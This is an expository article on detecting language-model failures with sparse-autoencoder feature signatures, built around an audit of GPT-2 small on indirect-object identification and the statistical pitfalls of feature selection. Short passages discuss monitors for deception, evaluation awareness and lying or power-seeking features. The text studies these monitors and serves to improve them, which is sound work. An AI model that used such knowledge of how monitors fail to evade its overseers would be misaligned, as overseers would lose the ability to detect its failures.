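# Can combinations of interpretable features detect specific failures of language models?

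## What is a feature-activation signature, and what would it have to detect?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It can fail in many ways, such as by stating falsehoods, contradicting a document it was given, complying with requests it should refuse, or repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. People mostly find these failures by reading the text or having another model read it. Since 2023, researchers have also been able to look for evidence inside the model by breaking its internal activity into thousands of components, called features, many of which respond to something a person can name. Some features activate more often when the model fails than when it succeeds, which suggests monitoring those features and raising an alarm when they activate.

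A feature-activation signature is a detector that uses a fixed rule to combine the activations of one or more features into a score for a named failure. Its builders choose the features, weights and threshold before they see the inputs used to test it. Its appeal is that the features have readable labels, which help explain each alarm. Showing that the alarms are correct on inputs more varied than those used to find the signature is a separate, harder problem.

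### Activations, the residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

A model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that starts as the token's original vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. The layers communicate only through it, so it is a good place to observe what the model is computing. The individual numbers in the vector mean little by themselves, because rotating the whole vector space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions through the space.

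A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that finds such directions. It takes one activation vector x, rewrites it as a few active features out of many thousands, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The upper line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one feature. The encoder multiplies that row by x, number by number, sums the products and adds the feature's bias from b_enc. The function σ then sets low results to zero; its simplest version, ReLU, sets all negative results to zero. With ReLU and a bias of −2.5, a feature whose products sum to 3.1 has an activation of 0.6, and one whose products sum to 1.9 has an activation of zero. The lower line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation, then adds up the results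 and the bias b_dec to get the reconstruction x̂.

During training the SAE adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the loss for one vector is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖W_dec,i‖

The left term penalizes poor reconstruction and the right term penalizes activity, so the SAE learns to describe each vector with few features. λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. The factor ‖W_dec,i‖, the length of a feature's direction, prevents the SAE from lowering the activity penalty just by shrinking its activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. The concepts that the features represent are not specified in advance.

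SAEs vary widely in size. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The SAE in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, has 24,576 features, 32 for each of the 768 numbers in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and a detector that uses only features has no access to whatever the rest contains.

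### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature a number but no name. Because there may be millions of features, researchers use another language model to name them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that runs the SAE over 10 million tokens of general text. For each feature, an explainer model reads 40 short passages on which the feature fired, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths given, and writes a phrase that describes what they have in common. A scoring model then tests the phrase by detection or fuzzing. In detection, it receives the phrase and a mixture of passages and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it has to judge whether the right tokens are marked. The paper estimates that a million features would cost about $200 to label.

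A label made this way is a hypothesis about the feature, and its quality depends on which examples the explainer was given. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the examples that activate a feature most strongly writes a specific label that fits those examples but not the weaker ones, while examples spread evenly across activation strengths can produce a label too broad to be informative. A label that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Some features can be understood only by their effect on the model's output. One in Google's Gemma 2 9B pushes the model towards words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

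Experiments give better evidence for a label. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program, and they tested other descriptions of it. The feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on a division by zero, but not on typos in English prose, so "typo" was the wrong label and "error in code" was a much better one. When they artificially increased the feature's activation on a program without bugs, the model output a false error message. They did not claim that the feature fires on all errors in code. It is generally easier to show that a feature fires only on its concept than that it fires on every instance of it. Most features are never tested this way and have only the explainer's phrase and a score.

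### From many tokens to one number

An SAE gives a value for every feature at every token, but a failure usually belongs to a whole prompt or answer, so anyone building a detector must choose how to combine each feature's values across tokens. Suppose a feature's activations over six tokens are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0. The maximum is 6, the mean is 1 and the last-token value is 0, so whether the feature signals a failure may depend on which of these the detector uses.

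Taking a feature's maximum activation across a text preserves a brief spike wherever it occurs. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the maximum to detect answers that contradict or go beyond the documents the model was given, and they offer a mathematical justification. If a feature fires rarely and independently from token to token, the information its maximum carries about the failure grows in proportion to the text's length and to the square of the difference between the feature's firing rates in failed and sound answers. This argument holds only while the feature is unlikely to fire in the passage. The maximum becomes unreliable in long texts because a feature that fires by accident on one token in a thousand will do so somewhere in about 10% of 100-token passages and about 86% of 2,000-token ones.

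Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi take the mean over the last three tokens of a short fill-in sentence, so that the position just before the answer dominates. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, read only the last token of the prompt, by which point the model has processed everything before it. This choice can change the result of a comparison. In preliminary experiments on prompts about bioweapons, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, found that the maximum over tokens worked better on machine-written prompts and the last token worked better on a set called "human". They were not sure why, but one explanation they offer is that the maximum gives the classifier about a hundred times more active features per prompt, and so more chances to rely on quirks of the machine-written text.

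### Three forms of signature

We write s_j for the collapsed activation of feature j. The simplest signature sets a threshold τ on one feature and flags the input if s_j ≥ τ. It is easy to understand and check by hand, but it works only if a single feature happens to correspond to the failure.

A logistic regression on k features gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of failure:

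p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + … + w_k s_k)))

Fitting means choosing the weights and the offset b so that p is high on the labelled failures and low on the rest. This is the standard form of a sparse probe. Building one also requires choosing k features from the thousands available. Kantamneni and colleagues take the features whose average activation differs most between the two classes, with k set to 16 for readability and 128 for performance. Xiong and colleagues rank features by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. They also replace each product w_j s_j with a fitted curve, so that a feature can have little effect up to some strength and a large effect beyond it. *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false statements), first reduces the set of candidate features by other means and then adds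 a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero.

The third form is a rule that a person writes. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea from computer security, where defenders share written rules for spotting attacks. Under its phishing rule, the system refuses if the model is creating content AND that content directs somebody to click OR grant something OR give personal information. An element counts as present if it has appeared on any token in a window, typically the whole conversation. *GAVEL* detects these elements with a classifier trained on the outputs of the model's attention layers, not with an SAE, but the same logic can be applied to SAE features. Bricken and colleagues instead let an algorithm build a small decision tree that tests whether each of three labelled features has fired, including one for dangerous pathogens.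 Such trees are easy to read, but they performed worse than logistic regression on the same features.

The baseline for all three forms is a plain probe, a logistic regression trained directly on the raw activation vector x, without an SAE. It has one weight for each number in x, but those numbers have no labels, so the weights don't explain its predictions. The probe takes little compute, and it can use everything in the vector, including what the SAE fails to reconstruct. If it detects a failure as well as a signature does, the features make the detector easier to interpret but don't improve detection.

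### What the score is supposed to be about

A failure detector may target a property of the input, as with the bioweapon prompts of Bricken and colleagues, a property of the output, as with the unfaithful answers of Xiong and colleagues, or a state of the model, such as an intention to deceive. Results about one kind of target do not carry over to another. For example, when a user asks for malicious code and the model declines, a detector of harmful requests should fire and a detector of harmful answers should not, even though the text contains the same dangerous topic in both cases.

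The targets differ in how people can determine the correct label. A person can label a request by reading it and an answer by comparing it with a key or a source document, but can't identify an intention just by reading the text. Researchers therefore usually set up two conditions, for instance by instructing the model to be honest in one and to lie in the other, and use the condition as the label. A detector then learns whatever separates the conditions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a case with a small Gemma model and prompts that look like either a test or ordinary use. A plain probe could distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but no single SAE feature came close to the probe's direction (the similarity never exceeded 0.20, where 1 means identical), and most of the features that differed strongly between the conditions responded to formatting.

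Labels make the confusion worse. A feature labeled "deception" may activate because the model is processing a novel about a swindler, though the label suggests that the model itself is lying. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The detector of Xiong and colleagues can score text written by a different model from the one whose features it uses. Since the model supplying the features only processes the mistake in that case, the detector must be picking up, at least partly, a property of the text.

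### Warning before a failure, or recognising one

A classifier that labels finished answers predicts failure only in the statistical sense, because any failure has already happened. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks for failures that begin at an identifiable token, called the onset. A monitor can judge the complete response, raise an alarm while the failure is under way, or warn before the onset, when there is still time to stop or redirect the model.

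One study tested plain probes on models that fall into repetitive loops. On two of three models, the probes gave their first alarm before most of the loops began, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. On the third, Mistral 7B, the alarms mostly came after the loop had begun, so the probes were better at detecting loops than at warning of them. Even for a failure as crude as repetition, finding a usable warning signal in one model doesn't guarantee finding one in another.

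Some failures can be predicted even earlier, before the model has written anything. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) forecasts errors from the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of the prompt, without using its activations. Similar claims about SAE features need care. The detector in *HalluSAE* takes a prompt together with a candidate output, which is closer to checking a draft than to forecasting, although the paper describes its flags as raised before the output is generated.

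### The measures

Suppose that a signature for wrong answers runs on 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the signature flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-failures that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, here 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the flagged cases are false positives. The base rate is the share of inputs that lead to failure, here 10%, and precision drops as the base rate falls. Accuracy is the share of all cases classified correctly, here 89%. A detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on these answers, so accuracy is a poor measure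 of how well a detector finds rare failures.

These rates all apply to a single threshold. If the builders raise it until the signature flags only 50 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones, recall falls to 50%, the false-positive rate falls to 2%, and precision rises to 74%. De Negri and colleagues fix in advance the share of sound responses that may raise an alarm, which is 5% in their main results. They then choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit on validation data, which they keep separate from the test data.

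AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three failures score 9, 6 and 2 and four non-failures score 7, 3, 1 and 0, there are 12 pairs of a failure and a non-failure. The failure has the higher score in 9 of them (four for the 9, three for the 6 and two for the 2), so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure how many failures a detector catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, or when the alarm comes. In the experiment on loops, a rule that checked only whether the response had hit the length limit got an almost perfect AUROC because every looping response ran to the limit, but that rule can't give advance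 warning because it detects a loop only after the response has reached the limit.

Cohen's d describes a single feature rather than a finished detector. It is the feature's mean activation on failures minus its mean on non-failures, divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures the typical spread within the two groups. With means of 4 and 1 and a spread of 2, d is 1.5. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call an absolute value above 0.8 a large effect, but if the two groups formed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.71. This conversion is rough because SAE activations are mostly zero and do not form bell curves.

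Each of these figures depends on the data used to calculate it. Researchers usually set aside part of their data for testing, which guards against a detector that has merely memorised its examples. An out-of-distribution test is stricter because its data differ in kind from the data used to build the detector. Kantamneni and colleagues built or borrowed eight such tests. In some, they changed the language of the prompts. In others, they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The detector's task stayed the same throughout.

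### What constructed prompts have in common

Researchers need many labelled failures and successes to find a signature, and the easiest way to get them is to construct prompts from a template or with another model's help. Prompts made in one batch share wording, layout and length. If any of these correlates with the failure, a search for features that separate failures from successes will pick it up as readily as the failure itself. Bricken and colleagues found that their classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, because the machine-written prompts containing them were mostly harmless. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, found that many of the features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are entangled with the prompt's format, its topic or the structure of the answer options.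 *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens of the vocabulary. A signature made of such features can score very well on new prompts from the same template, where the same correlations hold, and still be useless on prompts from anywhere else.

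## What happened when failures of a small model were traced to features?

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's preprint from May 2026 shows how easily a template can produce a signature of this kind. They looked for features that fire when GPT-2 small gets a simple language task wrong, and found one with a very large effect and a suggestive label. Their further checks contradicted their explanation of it. The experiment is small enough that a reader can redo much of the arithmetic by hand.

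### The task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of the second clause. A simple way to solve it is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

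Researchers traced this behavior to 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Heads in earlier layers detect that John has already appeared. Heads in layers 7 and 8 steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 copy Mary to the output.

How often the model fails depends on what counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small rated the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. That test compares only the two names, and the average probability of the right name was just 49%. The average gap between the two names' scores corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, so roughly half of the probability must go to other words.

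Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi use a stricter test, in which the model succeeds only if the right name is its most likely next word. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) also got different results from the two tests in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using the same model with their own prompts. The right name was more likely than the wrong one in about 99% of their examples, but it was the most likely next word in only about 91%, because a third word can be more likely than both names.

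### From 300 prompts to a list of features

The audit started with a script that filled templates with random names, places and objects to produce 300 prompts. In each prompt, one person hands one of eight objects to another. GPT-2 small completed 239 prompts correctly and failed on 61, an accuracy of 79.7%.

The audit takes its features from the layer 8 SAE in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), which was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. On an average token, about 65 of its 24,576 features are active, and the SAE's reconstruction accounts for 92.6% of the variance in the activations. At this layer, the model has already detected the repeated name, but the name movers have not yet copied the answer.

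The audit averages each feature's activation over the last three tokens of the prompt. In a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", those tokens are "the", "keys" and "to", so one of the three is the object itself. A feature that responds only to the object can therefore look like a feature of the model's answer.

The result is a table with 300 rows and 24,576 columns. For each column, the audit compares the 61 failures with the 239 successes using Welch's t, which divides the difference between the two means by its estimated uncertainty:

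t = (m_F − m_S) / √(s_F²/61 + s_S²/239)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a feature's activation in a group, and F and S stand for failures and successes. Welch's t-test doesn't assume that the two groups have the same spread, which suits features that are inactive in one group and active in the other. A large t gives a small p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no connection with failure. The audit also reports Cohen's d, which, unlike t, doesn't grow with the number of prompts.

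With 24,576 tests at the usual 5% level, chance could produce more than a thousand false positives, so the audit applies the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/24,576, or about two in a million, the next below 0.05/24,575, and so on. Once a feature's p-value is above its limit, that feature and all those after it count as not significant. The analysis takes about twenty minutes on a laptop.

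### An apparent success

After the correction, 146 features still differed significantly between failures and successes, and 105 had an absolute d above 0.8. The strongest, feature 17,491, had a d of 2.93. Its mean activation was 56 times higher on failed prompts than on successful ones, and it was labeled as detecting cryptographic keys.

Some features were more active when the model succeeded. Feature 10,036, whose label describes granting or offering something to others, had a mean activation of 2.75 on successful prompts and 1.19 on failed ones (d = −1.01). It seems reasonable that a feature for giving would be more active when the model correctly works out who receives the object, though the paper does not emphasize this explanation.

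The initial explanation for feature 17,491 was also reasonable. One of the eight objects was "the keys". According to this explanation, the word activates a direction that the model uses for cryptography, which interferes with how the model processes the names and leads it to choose the wrong person. The explanation had a strong statistic, a readable label and a mechanism, which is about as much as a search for signatures usually provides.

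### The word behind the feature

Sorting the prompts by object shows what the feature had found. It fires when the object is "the keys" and is almost silent otherwise.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys" (feature fires) | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| Seven other objects (feature silent) | 19 | 236 | 255 |
| Total | 61 | 239 | 300 |

GPT-2 small fails on 93.3% of the keys prompts and on 7.5% of the rest. The association between object and failure is far too strong to be chance (p ≈ 9 × 10⁻³³). But the feature adds almost nothing to the word. Suppose a detector only records whether the feature fires at all. It catches 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flags 3 of the 239 successes. For a detector with only two possible scores, counting ties as half, the AUROC is

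(1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 42/61 − 3/239) / 2 ≈ 0.838

The audit reports 0.839 for the feature's full range of activations, so how strongly it fires hardly matters.

The same method reproduces the other headline figures. If each prompt scores 1 when it contains "the keys" and 0 when it doesn't, the mean is 0.689 for failures and 0.013 for successes. The ratio is about 55 and d is 2.91, compared with the reported 56 and 2.93 for the feature. A program that searched the prompt for the word "keys" would do practically as well as the SAE feature, without needing access to the model's activations.

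Neither detector catches any of the other 19 failures. The 69% recall comes entirely from one object, keys, which the script happened to put in 15% of the prompts. If keys had been one object among a hundred and nothing else had changed, most failures would have gone undetected.

The feature's label is also too narrow. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, gives two automatically written descriptions of feature 17,491, both about encryption or managing cryptographic keys. Yet the word endings that the feature promotes most strongly include "stroke", "chain", "ring", "stone" and "pad", as in keystroke, keychain, keyring, keystone and keypad. Most of these words have nothing to do with cryptography, and neither does handing a friend the keys. The feature seems to respond to "key" in several senses. Bloom warned when releasing the SAEs that the examples on which a feature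 fires most strongly, which people commonly use to interpret it, can be very misleading.

It remains unclear why the model fails on "the keys". The audit counts any word other than the correct name as a failure, so the model didn't necessarily choose the wrong name, as was initially assumed. "The" is an obvious next word after "the keys to", as in "the keys to the house". If GPT-2 small writes "the", many of the 42 failures are sensible continuations that the scoring rejects, and the model may have identified the people correctly. The sheet of predictions released with the code could settle this.

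The effect may also be specific to the audit's prompts. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say earlier work treats the eight objects as interchangeable, but the templates that Wang and colleagues list always introduce the object with "a", so "the keys" doesn't fit them.

### Removing the feature

If feature 17,491 caused the failures, removing it should repair at least some of them. The 45 keys prompts were run again with the feature's contribution (its activation times its direction) subtracted from the residual stream at layer 8 at every token. The rest of the model then ran as usual. Accuracy fell from 6.7% (three correct answers) to 4.4% (two). Nothing changed on the other 255 prompts.

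The authors consider several explanations. The feature may only indicate that the word "keys" is present while the error arises elsewhere, perhaps in an earlier layer, or several features may carry the same information, so that removing one leaves enough of it in place.

Earlier work on this task suggests that redundancy is a serious possibility. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main name mover heads, other heads took over, and the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%, even though those three heads contribute to the answer in the intact model. A single ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part. Ablating this feature does rule out the simplest explanation, that this one feature at this layer is enough to account for the failures.

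A feature can detect failures without causing them, so the ablation result does not change the AUROC of 0.839. But it removes the main reason to expect the same feature to accompany failures in prompts that do not mention keys.

### Comparing it with raw activations

The study also tested whether the SAE was necessary. It compared logistic regressions trained on different numbers of top-ranked features with a baseline, a plain probe trained on the 768 numbers of the raw residual stream. The prompts were split into five parts, and each part was tested with a classifier trained on the other four.

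| Input to the classifier | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation over the five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Top feature | 0.839 | 0.035 |
| Top 5 features | 0.838 | 0.034 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 | 0.036 |
| Top 20 features | 0.872 | 0.032 |
| Top 50 features | 0.920 | 0.017 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 | 0.011 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 | 0.017 |
| Raw activations (plain probe) | 0.929 | 0.023 |

The plain probe matches the top 100 features, since a difference of 0.002 is much smaller than the variation between the five parts. The comparison may even favor the features slightly. The authors ranked them by d and kept the selection fixed, apparently using all 300 prompts. If so, they chose the features partly from the test prompts, an advantage the plain probe did not have.

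Going from one feature to ten brings no improvement, probably because the top ten mostly repeat the same information about keys. A signature that combines them therefore detects no more than a single feature does. The improvement comes between 10 and 50 features, presumably because the classifier starts to detect some of the other failures.

All these scores come from prompts that share the same templates and eight objects. Every training set and every test set contains many prompts about keys. There was no out-of-distribution test.

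### Drawing new prompts

The last check repeats the audit on the same model and SAE with five random seeds, which determine the names, places and objects the script draws.

The effect of the keys persisted. The failure rate on keys prompts ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%, with a mean of 85.2%, and overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%. The original run had the highest failure rate on keys prompts and the lowest overall accuracy, so its numbers somewhat exaggerate the typical result.

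Feature 17,491 had the largest absolute d only in the original run. Feature 7,536 ranked first in two of the other runs, and features 10,960 and 19,149 ranked first in one each. All three also had large positive values of d in the original run. The simplest explanation is that several features respond to the keys prompts about equally well, and small differences between samples determine which ranks first. A researcher who had started with another seed would have published a different feature, with a different label and probably a different explanation of how the model fails.

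### The other 19 failures

Repeating the analysis without the keys prompts left 236 successes and 19 failures. Only 5 features remained significant, down from 146. The largest d fell from 2.93 to about 1.40, although 31 features still had an absolute d above 0.8. Part of the drop in significant features is statistical, because 19 failures provide much less evidence than 61, and a real but moderate difference may no longer pass the Holm correction. The paper gives no clear explanation for the remaining failures and describes the keys as an outlier.

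The plain probe seems to pick up some information in the activations about the failures that don't involve keys, which a signature built around the most striking feature would miss. If the probe treats the keys prompts exactly as feature 17,491 does, then to reach an overall AUROC of 0.929 it would have to rank a failure above a success in about 80% of the pairs that involve no keys. The single feature does no better than chance on those pairs. The 80% figure is a rough estimate because it rests on 19 failures and on a score averaged over five small test sets.

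These failures may be a mixture of different kinds. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* searched about 9 million prompts for cases in which the model prefers the wrong name. GPT-2 small makes this mistake when the subject is Lisa and the indirect object is Katie, and it also does badly when Lisa is paired with several other names. Such errors are rare, making up 0.044% of the prompts for GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. Preferring the wrong name is closer to what most people would call failing to identify the indirect object than a continuation such as "the keys to the house" is. The audit gives both the same label, so a detector trained on that label can do well by learning whichever is more common.

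### How far the result reaches

The audit covers one small model, one SAE, one layer and one task, and its ablation removes a single feature. GPT-2 small cannot follow instructions or carry out a task as an agent. The paper proposes running the same analysis on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B with web browsing or similar tasks, but does not do so. It also does not recommend using the feature as a monitor, because the feature's score on these prompts mostly measures how well it detects one word. The experiment gives one case in which a significant, strong and readable feature turned out to track a word in the template, which doesn't establish that signatures fail in general.

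SAEs can do better on this task when researchers use them to study how GPT-2 small succeeds, as Makelov and colleagues did. They started from three properties that Wang and colleagues had shown to matter: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of a property, such as the indirect object being Mary, they computed the average activation over prompts with that value and subtracted the average over all prompts. They compared the resulting reference features with those of an SAE. They also tested on a template, names, objects and places kept out of the training data, which is a stricter test than the audit's random split.

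Many SAE features had clear interpretations, and exchanging a few of them could change the model's answer in the intended way. The best SAEs, which had been trained on the task's own prompts, came close to the reference features. The SAEs trained on general web text, like the one in the audit, were worse at both preserving the information needed for the task and controlling the answer.

Even the SAEs trained on the task missed properties that the model uses. At one point in the circuit, the activations carry the names of both the subject and the indirect object, and both affect the answer, but the SAEs had many features for individual indirect objects and hardly any for individual subjects. Makelov and colleagues attributed this partly to the stronger signal for the indirect object, because more subject features appeared when they weakened it. If a failure depends on the subject being Lisa,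 the activations could therefore contain that information even though no single feature of such an SAE represents it.

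## How does choosing among thousands of features mislead?

The GPT-2 audit had 82 times as many features as prompts and about 400 times as many features as failures. With so many features and so few failures, some features will match the failures by chance, and others will match something that happened to accompany the failures in that batch of prompts. Cancer researchers had the same problem two decades ago, when they began choosing among thousands of genes using data from about a hundred patients, and they have since measured how badly such choices can fail.

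### Many candidates, few failures

If no feature had any connection with failure, 24,576 tests at the 5% level would still give about 1,229 false positives.

With few prompts, even a perfect separation of failures from successes is weak evidence that a feature detects the failure. Suppose there are five failures and five successes, and each feature is equally likely to be on or off in each prompt. The probability that a given feature is on in all five failures and off in all five successes is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. About 24 of the 24,576 features will match this pattern by luck, and about 24 more will be on in all the successes and off in all the failures. Most real SAE features are on much less often. If each were on in one prompt in ten, the expected number of lucky matches would be only about 0.15 for each pattern. But a detector that takes each feature's maximum over a long prompt counts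 many more features as on, which brings the probability closer to one half.

With ten failures and ten successes, the expected number of single features that separate the two groups perfectly by chance drops to 0.02. Combining features brings the problem back, because there are 302 million pairs. Under the same coin-flip assumption, about 16 pairs would have both features on in every failure and in no success. Trying more layers, SAEs or ways of combining tokens adds more candidates.

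Chance effects can also outnumber real ones among the selected features. *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* reports a calculation for 20,000 genes, 200 of which truly differ in activity by a factor of two between two groups of patients. If researchers measure five patients per group and select the 200 genes with the largest differences, 182 of those choices will be wrong. Reducing the share of wrong choices to 5% takes 56 patients per group.

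### What a correction removes

The Holm correction used in the audit limits the probability of even one false positive. A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the chosen features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies this approach to SAE features with a method called knockoffs. Each feature gets a synthetic copy that imitates its correlations with the other features but is generated without the labels. A classifier is then trained on the features and copies, and a feature is kept only if its weight exceeds its copy's by a large enough margin. A useless feature is as likely to have a smaller weight than its copy as a larger one, so the number of copies whose weights exceed their features' by that margin indicates how many of the kept features are false positives.

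Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed. The paper describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, because a feature can be related to the label and still fail a strict test. The guarantee on the false discovery rate also depends on how well the copies imitate the features, and the copies are based on bell curves, which fit mostly-zero activations poorly.

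Both methods deal with associations that chance could have produced, but the association between "the keys" and failure was a real property of the audit's 300 prompts. A correction for multiple tests can't remove a confound like this. Multiplying the association's p-value by 24,576 to account for all the tests still gives only about 2 × 10⁻²⁸, and drawing more prompts from the same script would make that even smaller.

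### Counting prompts or counting objects

Those tiny p-values assume that the prompts are independent observations. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi built their prompts from 29 names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence templates, and whether GPT-2 small failed depended mostly on the object. Suppose a feature responds to exactly one of the eight objects, for reasons unrelated to failure. It has a 1 in 8 chance of responding to the object on which the model usually fails. Because there are only eight objects, such a match is weak evidence that the feature tracks failure, however many prompts mention each object.

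Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information in grouped data with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number per group, and ρ measures how alike the prompts in a group are, from 0 (no more than any others) to 1 (identical). The audit has about 37.5 prompts per object, and its failure rates imply a ρ of roughly 0.6. For a feature that depends only on the object, the 300 prompts are then worth about 13 independent ones.

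Comparing only prompts that match on the obvious properties can reduce this problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, grouped prompts by task, correct answer and length in tokens, and fitted linear probes to the scores of single SAE features within each group. When they pooled the groups of a task, differences between groups typically accounted for most of a probe's weight, so a pooled probe would mainly have contrasted answers and prompt lengths.

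### Two leaks in cross-validation

The audit's five-part test was five-fold cross-validation. It should expose a feature that predicted well only by chance, but it can't if information about the test prompts leaked into the choice of features.

The first leak comes from ranking features on all the data before splitting it. In the ten-prompt example above, a researcher might choose one of the 24 lucky features that are on in every failure, then split the prompts into five folds, each with one failure and one success. In each round, the classifier learns from eight prompts that "on" means failure and labels the other two correctly. The cross-validated accuracy is 100%, although the feature contains no information about failure. If the researcher instead chooses a feature in each round using only the eight training prompts, about 96 features will separate those eight perfectly, but each has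 an even chance of being right about each test prompt, so the expected accuracy is 50%.

The way to keep test labels from leaking into these choices is to repeat, within each training set, every step that uses labels, including ranking the features and choosing k, layer and threshold. The audit's fixed ranking appears to have this leak. Kantamneni and colleagues rank features on training prompts only, choose among methods by their scores on validation data, and report the chosen method's score on separate test data. They warn that picking the best of many SAEs by its test score could have made SAEs seem better than the baselines when they were not. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to evaluate them.

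The second leak occurs when prompts from one template, or about one object, end up in both the training and the test folds. The classifier can then succeed by recognizing the template. Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping each group in a single fold, so the classifier is tested only on groups absent from its training data.

Leaving out one object at a time would have changed the audit's main result. If the prompts about keys were held out, feature 17,491 would be barely active on the training set, so it would not be chosen under any sensible ranking. If another object were held out, the feature would be chosen but would be barely active on the test prompts. Its AUROC on each held-out object would be close to 0.5, compared with the reported 0.839. Leaving out sentence templates would not have revealed the problem, because the same eight objects appear across the templates.

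The groups therefore have to match whatever might be producing the result. Researchers often don't know in advance what that is, so it makes sense to try several groupings, such as by template, topic, source and the model that wrote the prompts. With only a few groups, the answer is imprecise. At least one of the audit's objects produced no failures, so AUROC would be undefined for a fold containing only that object.

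A single split into training and test data can also give an unusually good result by chance. *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer* describes reanalyses that repeated gene selection and testing over many different splits of the same patients. Many published success rates were higher than a typical split would give.

### Why the list of features keeps changing

The ten strongest features in the audit had similar values of d, between 2.66 and 2.93, so reruns with new seeds unsurprisingly put different ones first. A penalty on the classifier's weights can make this instability worse, because it tends to keep one of two nearly identical features and drop the other, and a few prompts may determine which.

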